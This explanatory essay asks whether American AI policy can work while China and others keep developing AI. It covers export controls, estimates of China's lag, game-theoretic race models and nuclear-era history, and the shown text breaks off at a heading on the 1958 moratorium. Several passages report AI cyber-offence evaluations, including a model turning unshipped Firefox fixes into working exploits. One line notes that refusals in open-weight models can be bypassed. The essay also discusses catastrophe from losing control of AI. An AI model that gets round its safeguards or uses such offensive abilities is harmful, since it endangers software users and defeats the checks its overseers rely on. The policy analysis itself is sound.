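# Can American policy on AI research work while other countries keep developing the technology?

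## What American policy can control and what it cannot

American policy on artificial intelligence (AI) consists of the budgets, laws, licences, military orders and international agreements through which the United States government influences who develops the technology, how fast, and with what precautions. American companies build the most capable AI models, so American policy can affect much of the most important research, but not all of it. Chinese laboratories are some months behind the American ones, and their government has military reasons to keep going. Several other countries also have AI programmes.

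American policy on AI research faces a coordination problem. If the United States slows its research because it is dangerous, and a rival carries on, Americans may lose their lead and face the danger anyway. If Washington tries to stop the rival, the rival may find another route to the same technology. If both governments agree to stop, each needs a way to know that the other has. Governments have faced the same problem with nuclear and biological research, computers, encryption and satellites. Like AI, these are dual-use technologies, with both civilian and military uses.

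### The instruments and whom they bind

The government's oldest instrument is funding for research at universities, national laboratories and defence contractors, which must follow its conditions if they accept the money. But frontier models, the ones at or near the highest level of capability reached so far, come mostly from companies funded by private capital. Private AI investment in the United States reached $285.9 billion in 2025, according to a report on Stanford University's AI Index by MeriTalk, a government technology news site. Companies with access to this capital can do without federal grants and the conditions attached to them.

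Domestic safety rules can require developers under American jurisdiction to test a model before release, report accidents or hold a product back. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* describes a voluntary White House framework for reviewing certain closed models for cyber risk, which reportedly leaves out models that anyone can download. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is responsible for most of the testing. NIST describes CAISI as industry's main contact in government for testing, and President Trump's AI Action Plan also directs it to evaluate Chinese models. However, CAISI can only test Chinese models and publish the results. Washington could ban these models at home, a possibility that El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026) mentions,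 but a ban would restrict American users, including companies such as Airbnb, DoorDash and Coinbase that have adopted Chinese models.

Export controls are laws that require a government licence to transfer listed goods, software or know-how to a foreign country or buyer. They bind American sellers and many foreign ones, because American rules can cover products that a foreign factory makes with American tools. Buyers can still try to smuggle the goods, find substitutes or develop their own, and the controls on AI chips since 2022 have given Chinese companies reason to try all three.

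Military directives bind the American armed forces and, through contracts, their suppliers. Since 2012 a Pentagon directive has required autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Pentagon can rewrite that directive at any time, and no foreign military has to follow it.

The United States can bind a foreign government only through diplomacy, and only as far as that government consents. After a summit in September 2026, VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, reported that the United States and China had agreed to keep talking about "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI, and to set up a channel for warning each other of dangerous incidents. Neither step limits AI research in either country.

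### Restraint, denial, agreement, acceleration

These instruments serve four courses of action. *Restraint* is a limit that the United States places on its own research or weapons, whatever others do. *Denial* is keeping a technology, or the means to build it, from a rival. *Agreement* is a limit that both sides accept, usually with verification, which means ways for each side to check that the other is keeping its word. *Acceleration* is treating a rival's progress as a reason to go faster.

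Few people defend large-scale unilateral restraint. In Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a satirical dialogue, a supporter of a pause keeps proposing a treaty with China while his opponent keeps attacking a unilateral pause that nobody has proposed. The piece quotes the campaign group Pause AI, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the researcher David Krueger, all of whom want a pause to include China. This is a fair account of the best-known campaigners. Smaller unilateral restraints are common, though, since any domestic safety rule that slows an American developer is one.

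The case for acceleration starts from the short American lead. David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, said that the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts." 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes him but argues against acceleration. It says that Chinese laboratories keep up only with American help, chips above all, so the United States could slow down if it withheld that help. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) starts from nearly the same premise but recommends both withholding the help and adopting AI faster at home. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, thinks that tighter chip controls and a crackdown on the copying of American models might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. It also expects safety talks with China to go best if the United States has a large lead. Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories for customers,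 so the policies it recommends are also in its own interest.

The disagreement is more about how to use the time that denial gains than about whether denial works. 80,000 Hours would use it to proceed cautiously. Anthropic wants a lead partly for the same reason, since it fears that companies in a close race will skip safety tests, but in its paper it asks policymakers to widen the lead first. By autumn 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had all backed some form of slowdown, El Financiero reported, but neither government seemed willing to attempt one.

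### The other countries

China comes first because it is the only other country with well-funded laboratories close to the frontier. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee that Chinese military and security agencies have long sought to use AI for defence and attack. Anthropic says the Chinese military has been procuring commercial models, including DeepSeek's, to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles.

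Russia has no laboratory of that rank, but Vladimir Putin told students in 2017 that whoever led in AI would rule the world. Israel's army used a system called Habsora to propose bombing targets in the Gaza war that began in 2023. In its 2025 defence review, Britain promised a "digital targeting web" that would link sensors to weapons by 2027. France set up a defence ministry agency for military AI in 2024, and India created a Defence AI Council in 2019. South Korea, which expects to run short of conscripts, plans to combine soldiers with AI-guided unmanned systems. It also makes much of the memory that advanced AI chips need, which gives it influence over any policy of denying those chips to other countries. The Gulf states supply capital and energy for data centres, and the United Arab Emirates' state-owned arms group, EDGE, builds drones and autonomous weapons.

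Most of these governments are American partners, and none is likely to overtake the United States soon. They matter because an agreement between the United States and China would leave them free to keep developing AI unless they joined it, and because chips or models that the United States withholds from China may still reach China through one of them.

### How far behind China is

Estimates of how far Chinese AI models lag behind American ones give the number of months since an American model first scored as high as the best Chinese model does now.

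In April, CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, and found its ability close to that of OpenAI's GPT-5, which was then about eight months old. CAISI used the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks to estimate an ability θᵢ for each model *i* and a difficulty δⱼ for each task *j*. Its method assumes that model *i* solves task *j* with probability σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ is the logistic function. This probability is one half when ability equals difficulty and approaches one as ability increases.

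Two other bodies publish comparable figures. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many benchmarks into a single capabilities index and keeps a running list of findings in *Open-weight models*. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters are published, so anyone can download, run and alter it. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, tests models for dangerous abilities. Its first public estimate, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, covers only hacking skills. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published the same month, covers a newer Chinese model.

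| Source and date | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro against public American models, five subject areas | about 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight against best closed models, general index | 4 months on average since January |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro against closed models, cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 against American models | about 6 months overall, 4 on cyber (from release dates) |
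| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 against closed models, cyber index | 6 to 7 months |

Some Chinese companies keep their best models closed, so the lag of Chinese models is not the same as the lag of open-weight models. The two are close, however, because the leading open-weight models of 2026 were Chinese. Epoch AI compared the two countries directly and found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. It is unclear whether the lag is growing or shrinking. The cyber lag measured by UK AISI was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 and had narrowed by July. But in late November 2026, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, expected pressure on Chinese laboratories to increase the lag to as much as nine months.

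The estimated lag depends on who picks the tests. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek reported for itself, V4 Pro looked only about two months behind. CAISI committed to its own benchmarks in advance and included private tasks that a developer cannot train for. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, likewise found that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. CAISI has a mandate to advance American leadership, which is a reason to check its findings against other sources. UK AISI and Epoch AI, which have no such mandate, also find a lag of several months.

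Kimi K3, a model that the Beijing company Moonshot released in July 2026, may well have matched American models at writing answers that people like, but it had not matched them in long, difficult operations, which are closer to what an army or intelligence service would want. Some observers think America has lost its lead. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) cited a text ranking on Arena, a site where people vote between models' answers. Kimi K3 ranked above Anthropic's Opus 4.8 there and cost 40 percent less. MeriTalk reported that Stanford's index had the best American model only 2.7 percent ahead in March. American models had a larger advantage on harder tests. For their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), UK AISI and CAISI gave the model a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. It reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the strongest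 American models. On 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser, it never gained full control of the target, while the strongest models did so about 20 times.

A lag of four to eight months is therefore a reasonable reading for 2026, with the low end coming from general indexes and some cyber tests. It leaves out a good deal:

- **The size of the gap in ability.** On CAISI's scale, GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800. Every 200 points triple the odds of solving a given task, so the American model had more than ten times the odds. If progress speeds up, this distance can grow while the lag in months stays the same.
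- **Unreleased models.** CAISI's May comparison covered only public models. In April Anthropic had given Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, to selected partners alone. Laboratories in either country may hold something better than they show.
- **Compute**, the computing power used to train and run models. 80,000 Hours puts the American total at roughly 16 times China's. In 2025 Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu together, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Two countries with equal models would still differ in how many copies they could run.
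- **Price and use.** Bloomberg Businessweek had several models build the same online coffee shop, and El Financiero gives the bills: $11.91 for Kimi K3 and $48.99 for Anthropic's Fable 5. A cheaper model that trails by half a year may spread further.

No benchmark measures how quickly an army puts a model to use. Anthropic thinks China could field a new ability within weeks. If so, a Chinese force that adopts an older model quickly could gain more than an American force that adopts a newer one slowly.

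### Four tests of an effective policy

Officials often call a policy effective when people obey it, or when the rival complains. Neither is enough here. The cases that follow, from nuclear secrecy to the AI proposals of 2026, all face the same four questions:

1. **Compliance.** Did those under American law do what the policy required?
2. **The rival's course.** Did the rival do something different because of the policy? The answer always involves a guess about what the rival would have done otherwise.
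3. **Danger.** Did the harm that the policy was meant to prevent become less likely or less severe?
4. **Cost.** What did the United States give up in sales, knowledge, military strength or the goodwill of allies?

Even if every American developer complied with a policy, the danger it targets could remain. If they all submitted their closed models to the White House review for cyber risk and accepted the resulting restrictions, GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, would still be free to download. In October 2026 researchers at Epoch AI used it on security fixes that Firefox's makers had published but not yet shipped to users. The model turned the fixes into working one-click attacks on six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. Refusals built into such a model offer little protection because, as CAISI notes, anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines can get around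 them. Firefox users would therefore be exposed to the same attack. The review could still delay the spread of stronger abilities that only American models have, and UK AISI regards the time before such abilities spread as the time defenders have to prepare.

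## How the prospect of military advantage produces a race

A rival's decision to change course depends partly on what it expects to gain by continuing. If military planners in two countries believe that better AI will win wars, each government has a reason to continue its research, even though it would prefer that both sides stop. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps show when that reason is decisive.

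### Two payoff tables

Suppose the United States and China each choose between restraint and racing without knowing the other's choice. Each cell gives the value of the outcome to the United States, then to China.

| | China restrains itself | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **The US restrains itself** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **The US races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China restrains itself, the United States gets 3 by doing the same and 4 by racing. If China races, the United States gets 0 by restraining itself and 1 by racing. Let *p* be the probability that China restrains itself. American restraint then has an expected value of 3*p*, and racing has 4*p* + (1 − *p*), which is 3*p* + 1. Racing is better by one point whatever *p* is, so more trust in China would not change the American choice. The same holds for China, so both race and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get from mutual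 restraint. To escape this prisoner's dilemma, the two countries have to change the payoffs, for example with a penalty of more than one point for racing.

Now suppose that racing against a restrained rival is worth 2 instead of 4. Restraint still has an expected value of 3*p*, but racing has 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1. Restraint is better when 3*p* is greater than *p* + 1, or when *p* is above one half. At *p* = 0.8, restraint yields 2.4 and racing 1.8, while at *p* = 0.3, restraint yields 0.9 and racing 1.3. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag together but may each run off after a hare. Joint restraint and joint racing are both stable, and each government's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Verification can help even without penalties, because it raises *p*.

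### Facts that decide which table applies

The two tables differ only in whether a country gains more by winning alone than by joint restraint. That depends on how large and lasting the winner's military advantage would be, how likely a race is to end in catastrophe, and how soon the other side would notice a breach.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) models a country deciding whether to break an agreement. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 and catastrophe is worth 0. If winning is worth 2 and losing is worth 0, the country gains by cheating when 2 × (chance of winning) × (chance of no catastrophe) is greater than 1. If the other side notices at once, the cheater wins about half the time, so any risk of catastrophe makes cheating worse than keeping the agreement. If the cheater can hide for long enough to win 80 percent of the time, cheating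 is better unless the chance of catastrophe is at least 37.5 percent. Faster detection could therefore turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, in which each side does best by cooperating if the other does too.

Some models produce a prisoner's dilemma because they leave out the possibility of an AI catastrophe. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), a country's security equals its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. Safety work slows the growth of capability, so a country that pauses alone always loses security. The paper's justification for the omission is that defeat by a rival is an immediate risk, while loss of control over AI lies in the future. Governments may think this way, but they could be mistaken.

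A country might gain a decisive advantage through an "intelligence explosion", in which each generation of AI quickly builds a better one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that this would also make loss of control more likely, and a country that loses control of its AI has no advantage. They therefore modestly lower their estimate of the expected benefit of racing while rivals do not.

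### A race in which the competitors cut safety

Governments and companies also choose how carefully to proceed. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that choice for any number of teams trying to build the first powerful AI.

Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. That team's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster. When µ is high, capability affects who finishes first more than skipping precautions does.

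If a team with a capability of 1.2 chooses a safety level of 0.9, and a team with a capability of 1.0 chooses 0.6, their scores are 0.3 and 0.4. The less capable team wins, with a 40 percent chance of disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team gains by changing its own choice alone. When teams know nobody's capability, including their own, a team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But the lower safety also adds a risk of ε in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at *s* = µ/(*en*), and if this value is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety.

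For µ = 2, the formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

More teams and more enmity both increase the danger here. But more teams can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. At µ = 4 and *e* = 0.5, the risk is nearly 5 percent with two teams and 4 percent with five, because only weak teams cut corners and the strongest of five teams is rarely weak.

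Surprisingly, the race becomes more dangerous when teams know one another's capabilities. The leader then takes just enough risk to stay ahead of the second team. Its safety level is its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. At *e* = 1, a lead of 0.2 leaves an 80 percent chance of disaster, while a lead of 1 leaves none. Because close races are the dangerous ones, published estimates of the Chinese lag, like CAISI's, might do harm if two hostile governments learn from them that they are nearly level. However, Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust an agreement needs.

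### When a pause serves a country's own interest

In the 2013 model, a disaster is never worse than the worst defeat. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) removes that limit. The preprint, which has not been peer reviewed, comes mainly from the Belgian university KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that wants to prohibit superintelligence (AI that far outperforms people in virtually all economically relevant work).

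Two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, each choose to race or to pause. Four quantities decide what is best for them:

- **The capability gap (Δ)** is the frontrunner's lead.
- **The winner's advantage (W)** runs from 0, where the loser does as well as the winner, to 1, where the loser gets nothing.
- **The cost of losing control (C)** is measured against the value of a safe win, which is 1. It falls on both states.
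- **Uncertainty (σ)** determines how much a given lead affects the result.

In this model, if both states race or both pause, the frontrunner wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/σ)), where Δ is its lead and a larger σ makes the lead matter less. A state that races and wins causes a catastrophe 15 percent of the time. A state that pauses avoids that risk but gives up speed. When the states are level and σ is 0.1, a state that races beats a rival that pauses 82 percent of the time.

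The preprint's formula for expected value then gives the following payoffs to either state, with W = 1:

| Outcome for one state | C = 1 | C = 5 | C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It races, the rival pauses | 0.57 | 0.08 | −0.53 |
| It pauses, the rival races | 0.06 | −0.43 | −1.04 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.33 | −1.08 |

At C = 1 the game is again a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better to race whatever its rival does. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome Preemption. At C = 5 the game is a stag hunt, which they call Trust. At C = 10 each state does better to pause even if the other races, which they call Safe Harmony. For evenly matched states, Preemption changes to Trust at a C of about 1.6, and Trust changes to Safe Harmony at about 8.9.

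A state has to fear catastrophe a great deal to pause alone. If both states race, the chance of catastrophe is 15 percent. If one stops, the other probably wins anyway, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to about 12 percent, while the chance that the state that stopped wins safely falls from 42.5 percent to 18.

The remaining outcome, Subversion, occurs only when one side has a clear lead. Suppose the frontrunner would win 88 percent of the time if both sides made the same choice (Δ = 0.2). When C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races to overtake it. When C is above 3.6, both pause.

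A smaller prize makes a pause easier. Lowering W from 1 to 0.7 reduces the thresholds for level states from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 5.9. Doubling σ to 0.2 lowers them to about 0.8 and 2.2, because racing then gives less of an advantage.

Aditya Sinha, in an opinion piece for The New Indian Express, used the model to criticise Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for wanting to slow AI while restricting China's chips. Subversion ends, he wrote, when the laggard becomes more afraid of catastrophe, "not when its chip supply falls". In the model, he is right about the laggard's incentives. If the gap grows from 0.2 to 0.5, the C at which the laggard stops racing rises from 3.6 to 4.1. But the wider gap also makes the laggard's racing much less dangerous. Its chance of overtaking a paused leader falls from 38 percent to 3 percent, and the risk of catastrophe falls from nearly 6 percent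 to less than half a percent.

### Testing the assumptions

Roussel and colleagues assumed a 15 percent risk after looking at surveys of AI researchers. The surveys found only that between 38 and 51 percent of researchers gave outcomes of this kind at least a 10 percent chance, so Sinha is wrong to call the 15 percent figure a survey median. If the risk is 5 percent instead, C must reach 2.9, rather than 1.6, before level states prefer a joint pause.

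The model's assumptions also favor pausing. A joint pause removes the whole risk, and one of the two states still wins a safe superintelligence afterward. If safety research made little progress during the pause, the states would gain less from it. Somebody always wins in the formulas, so σ measures uncertainty about who wins, not uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence at all, as Roussel and colleagues describe it. The model therefore does not cover a race for something that turns out to be impossible.

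Roussel and colleagues acknowledge other simplifications. Their model has only two states, each acts as one person, and a catastrophe would be equally bad for both. Neither can choose to proceed more carefully. The contest also ends when one state succeeds, although in reality the loser might continue and cause a catastrophe later.

Armstrong and colleagues likewise assume that the race has a single finish line and that every gain in safety slows development by an equal amount. That trade-off may not hold for military AI. Commanders have little use for a weapon that ignores orders, so some safety work also makes a system more useful.

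Two American law professors, Arbel and Tokson (2026), argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that the United States and China face an open-ended competition with no finish, in which knowledge leaks and a lead brings small, temporary rewards. If they are right, the winner's advantage is small, so the competition is more likely to be a stag hunt. Repetition can also make restraint possible in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the two countries play the first table year after year, and each threatens to race forever once the other has raced. A country that breaks restraint gains one point that year and loses two in every later year. Restraint holds if each government values next year's payoff at least a third as much as this year's and can see what the other did.

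The main exception to Arbel and Tokson's argument is AI that improves itself, since its first owner's lead might keep growing. They doubt that it would, because they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity. They also concede that the United States and its allies have held leads in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chip-making machines for decades. They think AI differs because its advances spread through papers, online services and researchers who change jobs. This is plausible for AI methods, but less so for the factories and data centres they depend on.

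In all these models, what governments do depends on the losses and gains they perceive. Roussel and colleagues think that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI. They cite President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park that year, and the safety institutes that followed. But Arbel and Tokson note that President Trump rescinded Biden's order as one of his first acts in office. In September 2026 he told reporters that people were warning about "things that won't happen" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*).

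### Military demand in Washington and Beijing

The Chinese army uses the word "intelligentization" for building AI into command, reconnaissance and weapons. China's 2019 defence white paper treated intelligent warfare as the next stage of war. The army's reported purchases of commercial models, including DeepSeek's, fit that doctrine.

American officials have been just as explicit. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people. Trump's AI Action Plan made "dominance" the aim. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the armed forces to build AI into a range of systems and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment means getting an AI system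 to do what its makers intend, so Hegseth was accepting some of the danger that the race models describe.

Trump said in September 2026 that "whoever wins AI wins". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had gone further a few days earlier, saying that if China pulled away on AI, "then nothing else would matter" (The Straits Times, *US' Bessent warns 'nothing would matter' if China wins the AI race*). He also said, "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause" (NDTV Profit, *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*).

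A government that took these statements literally should race in either payoff table, because Bessent puts the winner's advantage at its maximum and the chance of Chinese restraint at zero, and Trump puts the danger close to zero. But politicians' statements are weak evidence of what they believe. Bloomberg's reporter thought that Bessent's remarks were aimed at Americans who object to data centres near their homes. In May, Bessent had said that China was "trailing substantially", as IANS's *China trails US in AI race, says Bessent* reported. In November he presented the dialogue with Beijing as a way to address shared risks, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

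The administration's conduct does not quite match its language either. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, observe that Washington has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, for instance by letting Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. The United States would not be selling its rival the means to compete if winning the race were all that mattered.

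### Is China racing?

Rendall and colleagues quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, who says the idea that China is racing towards superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They agree that China does not appear, at least in public, to be trying to reach superintelligence first. So far they see less secrecy and looser technology controls than in the nuclear arms race. They also note that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which gain from light regulation and know more about AI than the officials they lobby.

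In *A Costly Illusion of Control* (The Cairo Review, 2025), the analyst Paul Triolo argues that American policy has turned the idea of a race into a real one. He says chip controls and talk of a decisive advantage have pushed China towards self-sufficiency and prevented cooperation on safety. He adds that the companies building China's most advanced models are civilian, with little or no connection to the army. Arbel and Tokson expect the race metaphor to produce the same spiral, in which each side sees the other's investment as aggressive and invests more in response. Political scientists call this a security dilemma.

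Several facts count against this view. In 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a plan to reach superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, cited him as a reason for the United States not to stop alone. Victor Gao, vice-president of the Centre for China and Globalisation, said in 2026 that China "will never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance". But Wu speaks for a company, and Gao's remark could mean only that China wants to prevent an American monopoly. A security dilemma would be expected to produce that motive, though it would still give Beijing a reason to keep developing AI.

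Triolo's point about civilian companies is weaker than it seems, because an army can download an open-weight model without the company's help. The Chinese army could use DeepSeek's models even if DeepSeek were entirely civilian. China may also still want to win the race even though it publishes its models. A country with fewer chips has good commercial reasons to publish, since doing so attracts users and outside developers.

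Much of the disagreement comes from using the word "race" for different contests. There is good evidence that China wants AI for its armed forces and wants its companies to match American ones, but much less that it has a state project to build superintelligence before the United States does. Beijing might therefore give up less than American officials assume by accepting an agreement that limited only superintelligence, while both armies would resist one that restricted useful military AI. But China is behind now, and its present conduct is weak evidence of what it would do if an American pause gave it a chance to take the lead.

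Racing can also increase the risk of war, which the payoff tables leave out. Rendall and colleagues think a state might attack rather than let a nuclear-armed rival gain a decisive advantage, especially if the rival's AI were visibly improving itself. They consider this unlikely for now, since most governments still regard superintelligence as science fiction. Triolo is more worried about Taiwan, which makes the most advanced AI chips. He argues that if Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI, that might lead it to move against the island.

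### The missile gap

The United States has already run one arms race based on a false estimate of Soviet strength. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket designed to carry a nuclear warhead between continents. American intelligence agencies soon estimated that the Soviet Union could have as many as 500 intercontinental missiles within a few years. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged American fears by boasting about his missiles. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on closing the "missile gap".

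The missile gap was in America's favour. Photographs from the first spy satellites helped analysts correct the figures, and in September 1961 a new intelligence estimate put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers. The real number was probably lower. The Kennedy administration nevertheless planned a force of 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The Soviet Union expanded its own force through the 1960s, and by about 1970 it had more intercontinental missiles than the United States.

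In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a mistake like this is dangerous even when the leader wins. At *e* = 1, a team that knows it leads by 0.5 chooses a safety level of 0.5. If it wrongly believes it leads by only 0.1, it lowers its safety level to 0.1, and the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 90 percent.

AI is harder to count than missiles, as Rendall and colleagues point out, because satellites cannot photograph a model's abilities. But American testers can download the best Chinese open-weight models and measure them, which nobody could do with a Soviet missile. An error as large as the one in 1957 is therefore unlikely for published models. An error that large is still possible about secret military systems and Chinese intentions, and the missile gap was largely an error about intentions. Analysts had estimated how many missiles Soviet factories could build in an all-out effort, which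 the Soviet Union had not made.

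## Nuclear weapons: from failed secrecy to limits that could be checked

The United States built the atomic bomb in a race against Germany, which had largely dropped out. American and British scientists, many of them refugees from Hitler, feared that Germany would build one first, and in 1942 the US government turned their research into a vast industrial programme, the Manhattan Project. At about the same time, the German authorities decided that a bomb would take more effort than they could spare and kept only a modest reactor programme.

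British intelligence concluded by the end of 1943 that Germany was making no real progress toward an atomic bomb. Proof came from the Alsos mission, a team of Allied scientists and officers who followed the advancing armies into German laboratories. Its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, wrote that papers found at Strasbourg in November 1944 settled the matter eight months before the first American test, according to the U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*. The Manhattan Project continued because by then it had factories, a budget and another target, Japan. Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist to leave its weapons laboratory at Los Alamos once the German threat had gone.

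### Secrecy and international control in 1946

After World War II, Congress made atomic knowledge secret while President Truman's administration offered to put atomic energy under international control.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, or McMahon Act, was the first American statute to restrict the spread of information, according to a history on the Federation of American Scientists website. The law, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (1946), gave a new Atomic Energy Commission ownership of all fissionable material, the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction. It defined "restricted data" as all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material or using it for power, unless the commission released them. Anyone who passed on such data to injure the United States could face the death penalty. The law also banned exchanges with other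 nations on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed.

Dean Acheson, the under-secretary of state, and David Lilienthal produced a report on those safeguards in March 1946. They thought inspection alone would fail, because a plant that makes reactor fuel can also make bomb material, and inspectors would have to judge the intentions of whoever ran it. They therefore proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own all fissile material, according to a history of the plan by Y-12, an American nuclear weapons plant. Under the plan, only the authority could lawfully run such plants, so finding a national one would itself prove a breach. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the authority would also do research, because a body that only policed others would know too little to recognise new threats.

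Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations in June. Baruch added penalties for violators and said no country should be able to veto them. The United States would begin to destroy its bombs once the system was fully working.

The Soviet Union wanted a ban and the destruction of existing bombs first, with controls later. It also refused to give up its veto or to let foreigners run its nuclear industry, according to EBSCO's encyclopedia entry on the plan. Its objection to the order had some force. As the controls came into effect, Moscow would have had to open its territory and stop its own work while the Americans still had bombs and the knowledge of how to make them.

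Better terms might not have helped. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. Soviet cables in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* show that his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, added international inspection to the Soviet proposal in November 1946, with Stalin's approval, after the Americans had attacked the proposal for lacking it. According to the Wilson Center's commentary, this was an effort to deny the Americans a political advantage, and it is doubtful that either Stalin or Molotov thought an agreement possible or desirable. Andrei Gromyko, who negotiated for Moscow, said forty years later that Stalin would never have given up his bomb and did not expect Truman to give up his. In December 1946 the UN commission endorsed Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining,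 but the vote had no practical effect because the Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council.

### The Soviet test of 1949

On 3 September 1949 an American weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska picked up radioactive dust on its filters. The Soviet Union had tested a bomb in Kazakhstan five days earlier. Burr (2009) shows from declassified papers that the CIA had called mid-1953 the most probable date for a first Soviet test, and repeated that estimate three days before Truman announced the explosion.

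Soviet spies had penetrated the Manhattan Project, most damagingly through Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team at Los Alamos. Burr estimates that they saved Moscow a year or two. By that estimate, perfect secrecy would have delayed the Soviet bomb to 1950 or 1951, still well before the date the CIA expected. Americans largely complied with the McMahon Act, but it could not have achieved even that delay, because Fuchs had handed over the essentials during the war, before Congress passed the law.

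The law did cut off an ally, Britain, which had contributed scientists to the Manhattan Project, so Britain built its own bomb and tested it in 1952. Congress began to loosen the rules in October 1951, when *Public Law 235* (GovInfo, 1951) allowed the commission to share some restricted data with other nations.

The test also ended a serious proposal for American restraint. In October 1949 the commission's scientific advisers, led by Robert Oppenheimer, recommended against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon. Truman overruled them in January 1950, largely because he believed the Soviet Union could build one too. The Soviets tested their first two-stage hydrogen bomb in 1955, three years after the United States.

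Stalin had tried to hide his test because he feared that the news would make the Americans speed up, and it did. NSC 68, an official report of April 1950, called for huge military spending in response. Burr adds that the bomb made Stalin more willing to approve North Korea's invasion of the South that year.

### The moratorium of 1958 to 1961

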